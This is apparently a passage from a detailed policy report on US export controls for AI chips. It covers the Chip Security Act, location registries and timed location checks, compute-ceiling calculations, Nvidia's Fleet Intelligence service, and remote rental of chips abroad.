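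A deadline for each chip's first location check, with a registry to show which chips had missed it, might have exposed the gap sooner. The servers were supposedly still in a warehouse in December, months after some of them had been delivered. A buyer that leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes for that long should have to explain why.

### What the entries leave out

A registry shows the regulator who owns the chips and how many they have, as well as where the chips are. If one company buys modest lots through a dozen resellers, each sale may look unremarkable, but the registry would show the total. BIS could also compare what sellers and buyers report, and investigate if a reseller reports delivering 500 chips but its customer has registered only 300. The number of chips an owner has also limits how much computation it can do.

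The registry would not list the owner's tenants, the jobs they run or the data they use. Suppose the Frankfurt cloud company rents a server to a hospital one week and to a missile designer the next. The serial number, owner and site stay the same, so the registry entry would not change. A conversion run on that server would not change it either.

Ownership is also difficult to track across borders. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to include re-exports from third countries, but they concede that some resellers and governments may not co-operate. If a distributor in one country sells to a reseller in another and neither reports it, the registry will still list the old owner. Other governments can also have trouble getting co-operation. In November 2026, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore was investigating possible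 false declarations about server purchases and complained that Super Micro had given it only limited help. The company said it had been responsive.

Some entries will be false from the start. If the allegations about the South-East Asian company are true, the registry would have listed it as the owner based on the same false documents that went to Super Micro. Comparing the seller's report with the buyer's would not have helped, because the alleged conspirators worked on both sides of the sale. A signed reply from the chip is much harder to produce than a false form, so the registry and the timed checks are more useful together.

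The other objection is that a complete list would help companies' rivals and hostile states. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all see export filings, but the government keeps them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. A registry would be even more sensitive because it would show how much computing capacity each company has and which data centres are worth attacking. Foreign governments might also dislike giving Washington a list of where their countries' AI chips are. Restricting access would reduce these risks, but inspectors and embassy staff need at least some of the entries to do their checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which accredited auditors could see the relevant export filings, and a registry could use something similar. BIS would first have to set up an accreditation system, since none exists yet.

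Owners are unlikely to register their chips voluntarily, and smugglers certainly won't, so a registry would need a law or licence condition requiring owners to report which chips they have and where those chips go.

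## What would the US Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department a year to require a check on covered chips that companies send abroad. The check would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally moved a chip to China or another restricted country. Commerce could accept timed replies to landmark servers, site inspections or certificates from trusted companies. It could also set up the chip registry that BIS lacks. The act would not require anyone to check what the chips compute.

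### From a House bill to the defence bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 as H.R. 3447. Its Senate counterpart is S. 1705. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill originally aimed to make companies such as Nvidia include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them.

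The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that Americans needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

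In June, Huizenga proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the most detailed recent text. By November the Senate's version of the bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties were pressing to keep it there, and scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had strengthened their case.

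Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported his support on 3 December. Eastland added that the act had undergone "minimal changes" and that negotiators expected to release the whole package within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The June text is the best guide to what the act would require until the negotiators publish the final wording, which could differ in its details.

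### What a check has to show

The June text would direct Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Secretary adds.

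This test is narrower than checking whether the owner has complied with its export licence. Suppose a cloud company in Frankfurt is licensed to run its chips there and moves them to Singapore without telling anyone. It may well have broken the terms of its licence, but a check that only ruled out China and the other destinations of concern would still satisfy the act, because Singapore is not under an arms embargo.

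The word "illegally" also matters because chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 can go to China under licence. Finding one there doesn't by itself show diversion, so someone has to compare the chip's location with the licence records.

The May 2025 bill was stricter than the June text. It required location verification outright, and export licence holders had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application or had gone to a different user. A chip can change users without leaving the building. The June text contains neither reporting duty. An unauthorised transfer could still break the existing export rules, which the act leaves in force, but the new mechanism would not have to detect it.

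Two qualifications weaken the June test further. The mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, and Commerce has to require it only to the extent consistent with its own recommendations to Congress. In the version the committee passed in March, the second qualification was "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The newer wording gives Commerce more discretion, because it would not have to require much if it had recommended little.

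### Four ways to comply

The May 2025 bill did not say which mechanisms would count. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* introduced a list, and the June text keeps it with some changes:

- audits or inventories, carried out periodically at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip;
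- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The certificates, which the June text calls "attestations", are statements by a company, not cryptographic proofs from a chip. A US company that issues one must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Frankfurt could probably meet that condition, but a server builder that sells its machines to a foreign customer could not. The Super Micro case allegedly began with such sales.

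Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept certificates from large American operators in Europe but require both timed checks and inspections of little-known buyers in South-East Asia. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, presents this flexibility as a strength, because on-site audits would suit data centres whose chips are kept off the internet and so can't respond to signals from a landmark.

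This flexibility would also let Commerce choose the weakest option. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the people being inspected can prepare for them, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The act neither forbids nor requires unannounced inspections.

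The act would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips, so ping-based checks would probably depend on the secret keys that chips already contain, and those keys have limited protection against physical attack. A later redesign might fix this, but the act wouldn't require one.

The registry is optional as well. Commerce "may" keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user, and may demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. The May 2025 bill would have allowed it to ask only licence holders. The wider reach would help with the re-export problem, since resellers and logistics firms could also be required to report. Rehman would make the record compulsory, and there is a good case for this because timed checks reveal much less without one.

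### Deadlines and reports

Most of the deadlines have grown longer since 2025. The dates in the last column assume that the June text becomes law in late December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | no such step | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | no such step | 270 days | September 2027 |
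| Commerce requires the first mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | must, within 2 more years | may, within 2 more years | December 2030 |

Rehman thinks this is much too slow, though she notes that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. The extra time would be useful, because Commerce would have to consult the public and explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. Those countries might object to their data centres answering a server acting for Washington.

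The requirement would apply to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers. On the most natural reading, it would not apply to chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. In practice, it would therefore not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that CNAS and Epoch AI believe smugglers have already moved to China, unless manufacturers added location checks to older chips through a software update and the people running those chips installed it.

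Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report possible diversion or tampering, so Commerce could leave it out. The March version said that the rule "includes" this duty.

If Commerce does include a reporting duty, it would be stricter in one respect than the original. The May 2025 bill required a report only when there was "credible information" that something was wrong. The newer wording would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time to check or repair it, that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report even without evidence of smuggling. Many of these reports would have innocent explanations, but BIS would at least learn which chips had stopped responding. The June text leaves Commerce to clarify, after public comment, exactly who has to report. Breaking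 the rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law, and carry the same penalties.

### Why a smuggled chip would keep working

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip work only inside a set area. The June text says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require either, or any other mechanism that might hinder how a chip works. A regulator might find a chip in Shanghai, but as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, the act would provide no way to switch it off.

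*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker. It prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require kill switches, but it doesn't change Commerce's other export-control powers. Whether those powers would let Commerce require a kill switch is a separate legal question.

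Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wanted to go further than the bill. Before it was introduced, he told Reuters that he planned to direct regulators to write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose a separate licensing law in the new year, which would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. That would make a stolen chip much less useful, but it would carry the same risk to lawful owners as automatically shutting down chips that fail a location check.

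### Chips at home, and what chips compute

The act would not require location checks on covered chips in the United States, even those rented by customers on other continents. If a smuggler bought a chip there, the act would not require a check until the chip left the country, and the smuggler would not declare the export. A check would help in that case only if the manufacturer had built it into every chip, including those for the American market. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres would also be exempt.

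The bigger omission is that all four kinds of mechanism deal with a chip's location, and none would show what the chip was computing. A developer in a permitted country could do a conversion run on a server that passed an audit, had a valid certificate and answered every ping. Mast has said he is worried about military use, but the act would verify only that a chip had not gone to a listed country.

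The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, as a possible later requirement. The July 2025 draft appears to strike this out, and the June 2026 text doesn't mention it. The remaining catch-all would require the study of stronger mechanisms to cover any other method that the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips.

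Commerce could therefore still examine workload checks. It might even try to require them, since the stronger mechanisms are meant partly to improve compliance with export-control law, which includes rules on end use. But the act would restrict mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality and instruct Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. A company whose work was being inspected would surely cite both provisions. Any such requirement could take until the end of 2030, and the act would not oblige Commerce to issue one.

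The June text also requires Commerce's initial assessment to identify mechanisms that could verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". The text doesn't define "accessed", but the word could cover a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia in breach of US rules, or an intruder running jobs with a stolen password. A location check would detect neither, because the chip stays where it is.

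The phrase "or accessed" doesn't carry over into the binding test, which mentions only illegal diversion to destinations of concern. Commerce would have to look for ways to detect illegal access, but in the same assessment it would recommend mechanisms that detect "diversion and smuggling". Even if the negotiators keep the phrase in the final bill, it would commit Commerce only to a study. Other measures address remote access, including a Commerce rule of November 2026.

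### Is the technology ready?

While the bill was being prepared, Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already had much of it built in. The independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAIS Action Fund makes a similar case, citing the prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and the company's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

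The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, disagreed, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without first deploying it.

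The fund is right about the Catch-22, but a prototype still can't show how lawful owners would fare in a worldwide network, so the trade associations' description "untested" is fair. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because the act accepts inspections and certificates as well as pings, and it limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. A phased start in a few high-risk countries would be one way out of the Catch-22, and the act allows Commerce to vary its requirements by region.

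Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled that Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had said "yeah, of course we can do this" about implementing the measures.

This is Foster's account of a private conversation, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster co-sponsored the bill, and he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Still, his account is plausible, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already includes a location check. It also contradicts the trade association less directly than it first appears to, because Nvidia's engineers could be confident about their own chips while other members, with different products and customers, were not.

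Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. Infobae reports that the company told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion found by officials and journalists was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Nvidia was talking only about known cases, and their low number is a poor argument against a law meant to uncover more. The company's position may be shifting. The Republican chairman of the House China committee said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had softened his opposition to anti-diversion laws after members of Congress questioned him in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

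Security is a harder objection to answer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit, fears that the mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. A ping-based check needs new firmware on the chip and a path through the data centre's firewall, and an attacker might exploit either. Good engineering can reduce this risk, and using audits instead avoids it, but a firmware flaw shared by every exported chip would be serious.

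The sponsors included a cybersecurity safeguard early but later weakened it. The July 2025 draft would not have directed Commerce to require anything that might "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The later June text changed this to "meaningfully undermine". Commerce would have to consider new vulnerabilities when it studied stronger mechanisms, but that study isn't due until a year after the first mechanisms take effect.

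### Would it drive customers away?

Some opponents accept that location checks are possible but argue that they would cost American companies sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, so the rules did not apply to their sales. He expects the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to similarly push customers towards Chinese suppliers. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

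The satellite story is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence about location checks. Huawei made those sales in China, where the United States restricts its own companies, so they reflect the export restrictions. A customer in Japan or Germany would face a much smaller burden, perhaps a firmware update and an occasional query. The worry is stronger if buyers distrust the principle. Some may not want a chip subject to US checks, however small the burden, and nobody has measured how many.

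The sponsors argue that checks could make it easier to sell chips abroad. The May 2025 bill envisioned larger and faster shipments to partner countries once the United States could tell where the chips went. The June text would require the Commerce Department to report any recommendations for relaxing the rules on where companies can send chips that have the mechanisms, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules will be relaxed.

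The Secretary of Commerce could waive the requirements only after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to find that existing export-control powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of rival foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

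## What do location data say about what a chip is computing?

Location data reveal almost nothing about a chip's workload. A timed check produces a random number, a signature and a time, and none of these depends on whether the chip is answering a shop's customers or training a military model. Combined with a count of the chips, location data can set an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects much more than a location check needs, but the report that customers can give to auditors covers which chips they have and where, not what the chips have been doing.

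### Two chips in one building

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore has two H100s in neighbouring servers. It rents one to an online shop, whose chatbot answers questions about late parcels, and the other to a contractor who is fine-tuning an image model to find air-defence radars. A landmark server across the city checks the locations of both chips.

| What the landmark records | Chip running the chatbot | Chip fine-tuning the radar model |
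|---|---|---|
| Random number sent | A new number | Another new number |
| Signature returned | Valid for this chip's key | Valid for this chip's key |
| Shortest round trip | 0.8 milliseconds | 0.8 milliseconds |
| Greatest distance, at the speed of light in fibre | 80 km | 80 km |

The signatures differ only because each chip has its own key and received its own random number. The calculation uses nothing about the model in the chip's memory. If the two customers swapped chips, the landmark would detect no change.

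A heavy workload could lengthen the timing slightly, because a busy server may take longer to pass on the message. Network congestion causes similar delays, and a landmark that keeps only the shortest of 20 timings discards most of the delay from either cause. Any remaining delay would suggest at most that the server was busy, which is true of both servers here.

Each chip's reply shows that it has power and a network connection and is within 80 km of the landmark. The registry lists who owns the chip and where it should be. Together, these are enough to show that the chip isn't being shipped to Shenzhen. A year of daily replies is better evidence than a single reply, because a smuggler would struggle to bring a chip back for every check. But daily replies don't show that the chip did any work, since an idle chip can send them too.

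### The most a site could have computed

A chip can do only so many operations a second, so anyone who knows how many chips a site has can work out the most computation it could have done in a given time. This is the compute ceiling:

compute ceiling = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. For a site with 10,000 H100s, the ceiling over 90 days is:

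10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Real jobs fall well short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If the 10,000 chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who wants to rule something out should use the peak figure, because it is an upper limit however well the operator runs the site. The lower figure depends on a guess about efficiency, which an operator with good engineers might beat.

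Suppose the regulator wants to know whether a site could have trained a large foundation model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| H100s at the site | Ceiling over 90 days (FLOP) | Work done in 90 days at 40% of peak (FLOP) | Shortest possible time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² | about 400 years |
| 100 | 8 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ | about 32 years |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | about 3 years |
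| 10,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | about 4 months |

A site with 100 chips can't have trained this model, and the regulator can establish that without looking at any of the owner's data. This is the strongest conclusion about computing that location checks support, and it is useful if the main worry is a secret training run on the scale of the leading developers' runs.

The ceiling is only as accurate as the count of chips. A chip can compute without replying to a landmark, so the regulator should count every chip the owner is known to have, whether or not it replied. Unregistered chips would raise the true ceiling above the calculated one. If the site above had another 10,000 H100s that nobody had reported, it could do the 10²⁶ FLOP in two months.

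An owner might also spread a job over several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the same combined ceiling as one site with 10,000, although slower connections between buildings would make the chips harder to use together. The regulator should work out a ceiling for each owner as well as for each site. The ceiling also depends on the number format. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a ceiling based on 16-bit speed would be too low for a developer who managed to do most of the training in 8 bits.

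The calculation does not distinguish between jobs that fit under the ceiling. The 10,000 chips could have spent the 90 days on one big training run, thousands of small ones or chatbot replies, and the ceiling would still be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One eight-chip server running at half its peak for a week performs about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one part in 30,000 of that total. A conversion run of that size would fit under the ceiling of every site in the table, including the one with eight chips.

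### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for running data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The company promotes it mainly as a maintenance tool for finding chips that overheat, fail or sit idle. It has since become Nvidia's main answer to questions about smuggling.

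The service relies on an agent, a small open-source program that the customer installs on each server. The agent sends data from the chips and the server to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can see them on a dashboard. In its general availability announcement, Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and says that it collects only machine telemetry and state data. Telemetry is operating data that a chip reports, such as utilisation, power draw and temperature.

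According to Nvidia's published description (2026), the agent monitors each chip's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes. It also covers the server's ordinary processor, memory, disk and network use, and its drivers and other supporting software. By default, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the agent exports health data every minute, inventories the hardware every hour and checks the chips' integrity once a day.

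The integrity check is a form of attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the results with a key that Nvidia can trace to its certificates. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This is much better evidence of a chip's identity than a sticker, but it is available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. H100s and H200s belong to the older Hopper generation, which the service can monitor but cannot attest.

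Passing the firmware check doesn't identify the workload either, because the same genuine firmware can run the shop's chatbot or the contractor's radar model. The check would detect tampered firmware, but the contractor has no need to tamper with it.

### How it estimates location

Each entry in the service's inventory report can include a city, country, region, latitude and longitude. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists no field for a margin of error or for the measured delay, so an auditor can't tell from the report whether a server's coordinates are accurate to 10 km or 1,000 km. In Singapore, that difference would determine whether the auditor could tell which side of the causeway to Malaysia the server is on.

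Nvidia's documentation does not explain how the service determines these coordinates. According to TRT World, the version Nvidia demonstrated before the launch relied on reply delays. The Decoder reported that it was about as accurate as other internet-based services.

The Decoder also says the customer's software measures the delay, whereas in the landmark designs a trusted server does. If Nvidia's agent measures it on the customer's own machine, a dishonest customer could edit the software to report a shorter delay. Nvidia may well have a safeguard against this, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has not specified how it will verify locations during audits.

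The dashboard also groups servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Nvidia's *Usage* guide shows that the customer can type in the zone's name when enrolling a server. This label is convenient for the operator, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence of where the server is.

### Who sees which data

The operator sees the most, through a dashboard that graphs each server's utilisation, temperature and power. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives the default retention period for the data as 365 days. Cloud companies and their tenants have separate views of some alerts.

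Nvidia's cloud service holds what the agent sends, and the operator controls much of that. The operator can stop the export of performance data, switch off the inventory or the integrity check, or remove the agent's credentials so that it sends nothing. It can also run the agent offline and write the results to a local file.

| Data | Held by Nvidia's cloud service on default settings | In the inventory report |
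|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and serial numbers | Yes | Yes |
| City, country and coordinates | Yes | Yes |
| Result of the integrity check | Yes, for Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes, for Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Utilisation, power and temperature | Yes | No |
| The model, its training data and its purpose | No | No |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. This is consistent with the table if some customers don't export the data, or if Nvidia stores data for customers without routinely looking at it. The second explanation would be less reassuring to customers, because a court or government agency could order Nvidia to hand over data it already holds.

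BIS appears to get no direct feed of the data. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Customers would most naturally do this by downloading the inventory report and passing it to BIS.

BIS could work out a compute ceiling from the report, which lists each server's chip type and number of chips, when the server joined the service and when the operator removed it. A server with eight H100s that joined on 1 March and left on 30 May could have done at most 6 × 10²² FLOP in those 90 days. It might have done more work before it joined or after it left.

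If BIS also had the utilisation graphs, it could replace the guess of 40 per cent with a measurement. It would need to interpret that measurement carefully, because "utilisation" on Nvidia's chips usually means the share of time when the chip was doing something, which can be much higher than the share of its peak speed that it reached. A better estimate of how much work a site did would still not show what the work was for.

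### What a signed report proves

Customers can ask Nvidia to sign the inventory report cryptographically. An auditor can then check the signature with a free tool and Nvidia's public key, without having to trust the customer who supplied the file. According to Nvidia's *Reports* page, a successful check proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since.

The signature prevents the most obvious fraud, in which an owner edits a spreadsheet before sending it to BIS. It doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the customer chooses which dates, compute zones, groups of servers and tags the report covers before downloading the signed copy. The auditor needs a registry, or at least the seller's delivery records, to know how many chips the report should contain.

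The signature also doesn't prove that the agent sent accurate data. The integrity check covers the chip's firmware and configuration, but the agent runs on a server the customer controls. A Blackwell chip with a valid attestation is hard to fake, while for an H100 the service has no attestation to check a false serial number against.

Some features of the service would help an auditor. Since version 1.7 it can automatically remove servers that have been offline for a set period, but these servers still appear in the inventory report, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. An operator therefore can't make a server disappear from the record just by unplugging it and waiting. The dashboard also shows what percentage of machines was online on each of the last 10 days, so an auditor with access could ask about a sudden drop. But the customer can set how long the service keeps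 data, so an audit rule would need to specify a minimum period.

### From an option to a condition of business

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool then covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came the day before Huang was due to answer questions from members of the House behind closed doors.

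The requirement is Nvidia's own, and no government rule compels neoclouds to use the tool. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, had reported earlier in November that cloud companies in South-East Asia needed to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so losing that status would hurt their business. The wider requirement may work in the same way, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no start date.

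The requirement improves on a voluntary tool. The companies it covers rent chips to strangers, and some operate in the countries through which smugglers allegedly send servers to China. An honest neocloud would find it easier to account for its chips, and one that refused to enrol would attract attention. But Nvidia would have to specify which settings a provider must leave on, because the present software lets the operator switch off the inventory. The figure of 100,000 chips shows how widely customers have installed the tool but, as TecnoAndroid points out, not how well it works against diversion. Chips already smuggled to China are unlikely to be among the 100,000.

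The requirement also leaves out many buyers. A university, a telecoms company or a manufacturer that buys chips for its own use isn't a neocloud, and neither is a shell company that never intended to open a data centre. Physical checks after delivery could reach some of them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended its dealings with Megaspeed in November by saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If Huang is right, Megaspeed's chips did not go missing, but the count would not show who rented them or what those customers ran.

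### Confidentiality and the question of backdoors

TRT World reports that security specialists think developers can build location verification without compromising the chip's security or the customer's confidentiality. The confidentiality claim is persuasive for a bare timed check, because the landmark sends a random number and gets back a signature, and neither contains anything from the model or the data on the chip.

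Location check results, like a registry, would still be commercially sensitive because they show which chips are on, roughly where they are and when they stop replying.

Fleet Intelligence raises a bigger concern because it also exports performance data. Minute-by-minute graphs of utilisation and power would show when a company was busy, and perhaps when it had started a big project. Nvidia would hold those graphs for companies that may compete with its other customers or with its own cloud business. Nvidia presents the data as managed by the customer, and says it will gather anonymous fault signals from all installed chips to predict failures better. A customer who wants only to prove location could switch off the performance data and still send the inventory.

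A location check that carries no customer data protects the privacy of the online shop and the contractor with the radar model equally, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use such checks to police how people use chips. Any check that could tell the two customers' jobs apart would have to reveal something about both.

China has also objected, for a different reason. In 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, asked Nvidia whether tracking features could act as backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system. It was concerned that the United States might use them to reach secure Chinese systems. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), and argued that such features would give hackers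 a way in. When it introduced Fleet Intelligence that December, Nvidia repeated the denial and added that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology".

These statements are consistent with offering a location service, since customers install the agent themselves and can remove it, and Nvidia says the agent can't change how a chip works. But "no hardware tracking" means only that the chips don't report their position by themselves. A timed check could still locate them without tracking hardware, because it uses the secret key that data-centre chips already contain.

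A timed check also gives far less access than the regulator described, because timing a chip's reply doesn't let the landmark read files or stop a program. The harder question for a Chinese buyer is whether to trust the software that makes the check possible. Anyone can read the code of Nvidia's agent, which should settle most doubts about what that program sends. But the chip's firmware is proprietary, so an outside buyer would find it much harder to confirm that an update adding location checks did nothing else. TRT World reports the regulator's suspicion but gives no evidence that a backdoor exists.

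## Can location checks tell who is using a chip?

A location check cannot tell who is using a chip, because it times the chip's reply and the user may be in another country. Chinese companies that cannot lawfully buy covered chips have rented them in data centres abroad, where the chips pass every location check because they never move. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply covered chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and similar countries. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, so renting a few chips would not normally reach it. The rule relies on chip sellers and cloud companies to find out who their customers are.

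### Renting a chip from another country

Remote access means using a chip over a network from another place, usually by renting it from a cloud company. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to fine-tune an image model on eight H100s in Singapore.

1. The company opens an account with a Singapore cloud provider and pays for a server by the hour.
2. The provider assigns it a server and sends the login details.
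3. The company uploads its training program, its labelled pictures and a copy of the original model.
4. The chips train the model while engineers follow the progress from Shenzhen.
5. The company downloads the fine-tuned model and deletes its files from the server.
6. The provider rents the server to someone else.

Only data crosses the border. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The company can download it in about 19 minutes at 100 megabits a second, then run it on its own computers.

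The distance hardly hinders the engineers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal in fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip. That delay would be far too long between chips working on the same job, but these eight chips are in one server and rarely have to wait for the engineers.

All this time, a landmark server, a registry and an inspector would agree that eight genuine chips were exactly where they should be.

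Timing the customer's computer instead might not reveal where the customer is, because the customer could rent an ordinary computer in Singapore and log in through it. The provider would then be timing the rented computer. A customer's password works from any computer, unlike the key a chip uses to sign a challenge, which should exist only on that chip.

### How renting became a way round the controls

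The licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China dates from October 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers their subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive chips, but it was much less clear whether a Malaysian cloud company needed one to rent chips to that subsidiary. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

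National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips then rose in China's neighbours, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Companies had less reason to smuggle chips that they could apparently rent legally. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies but gave no breakdown.

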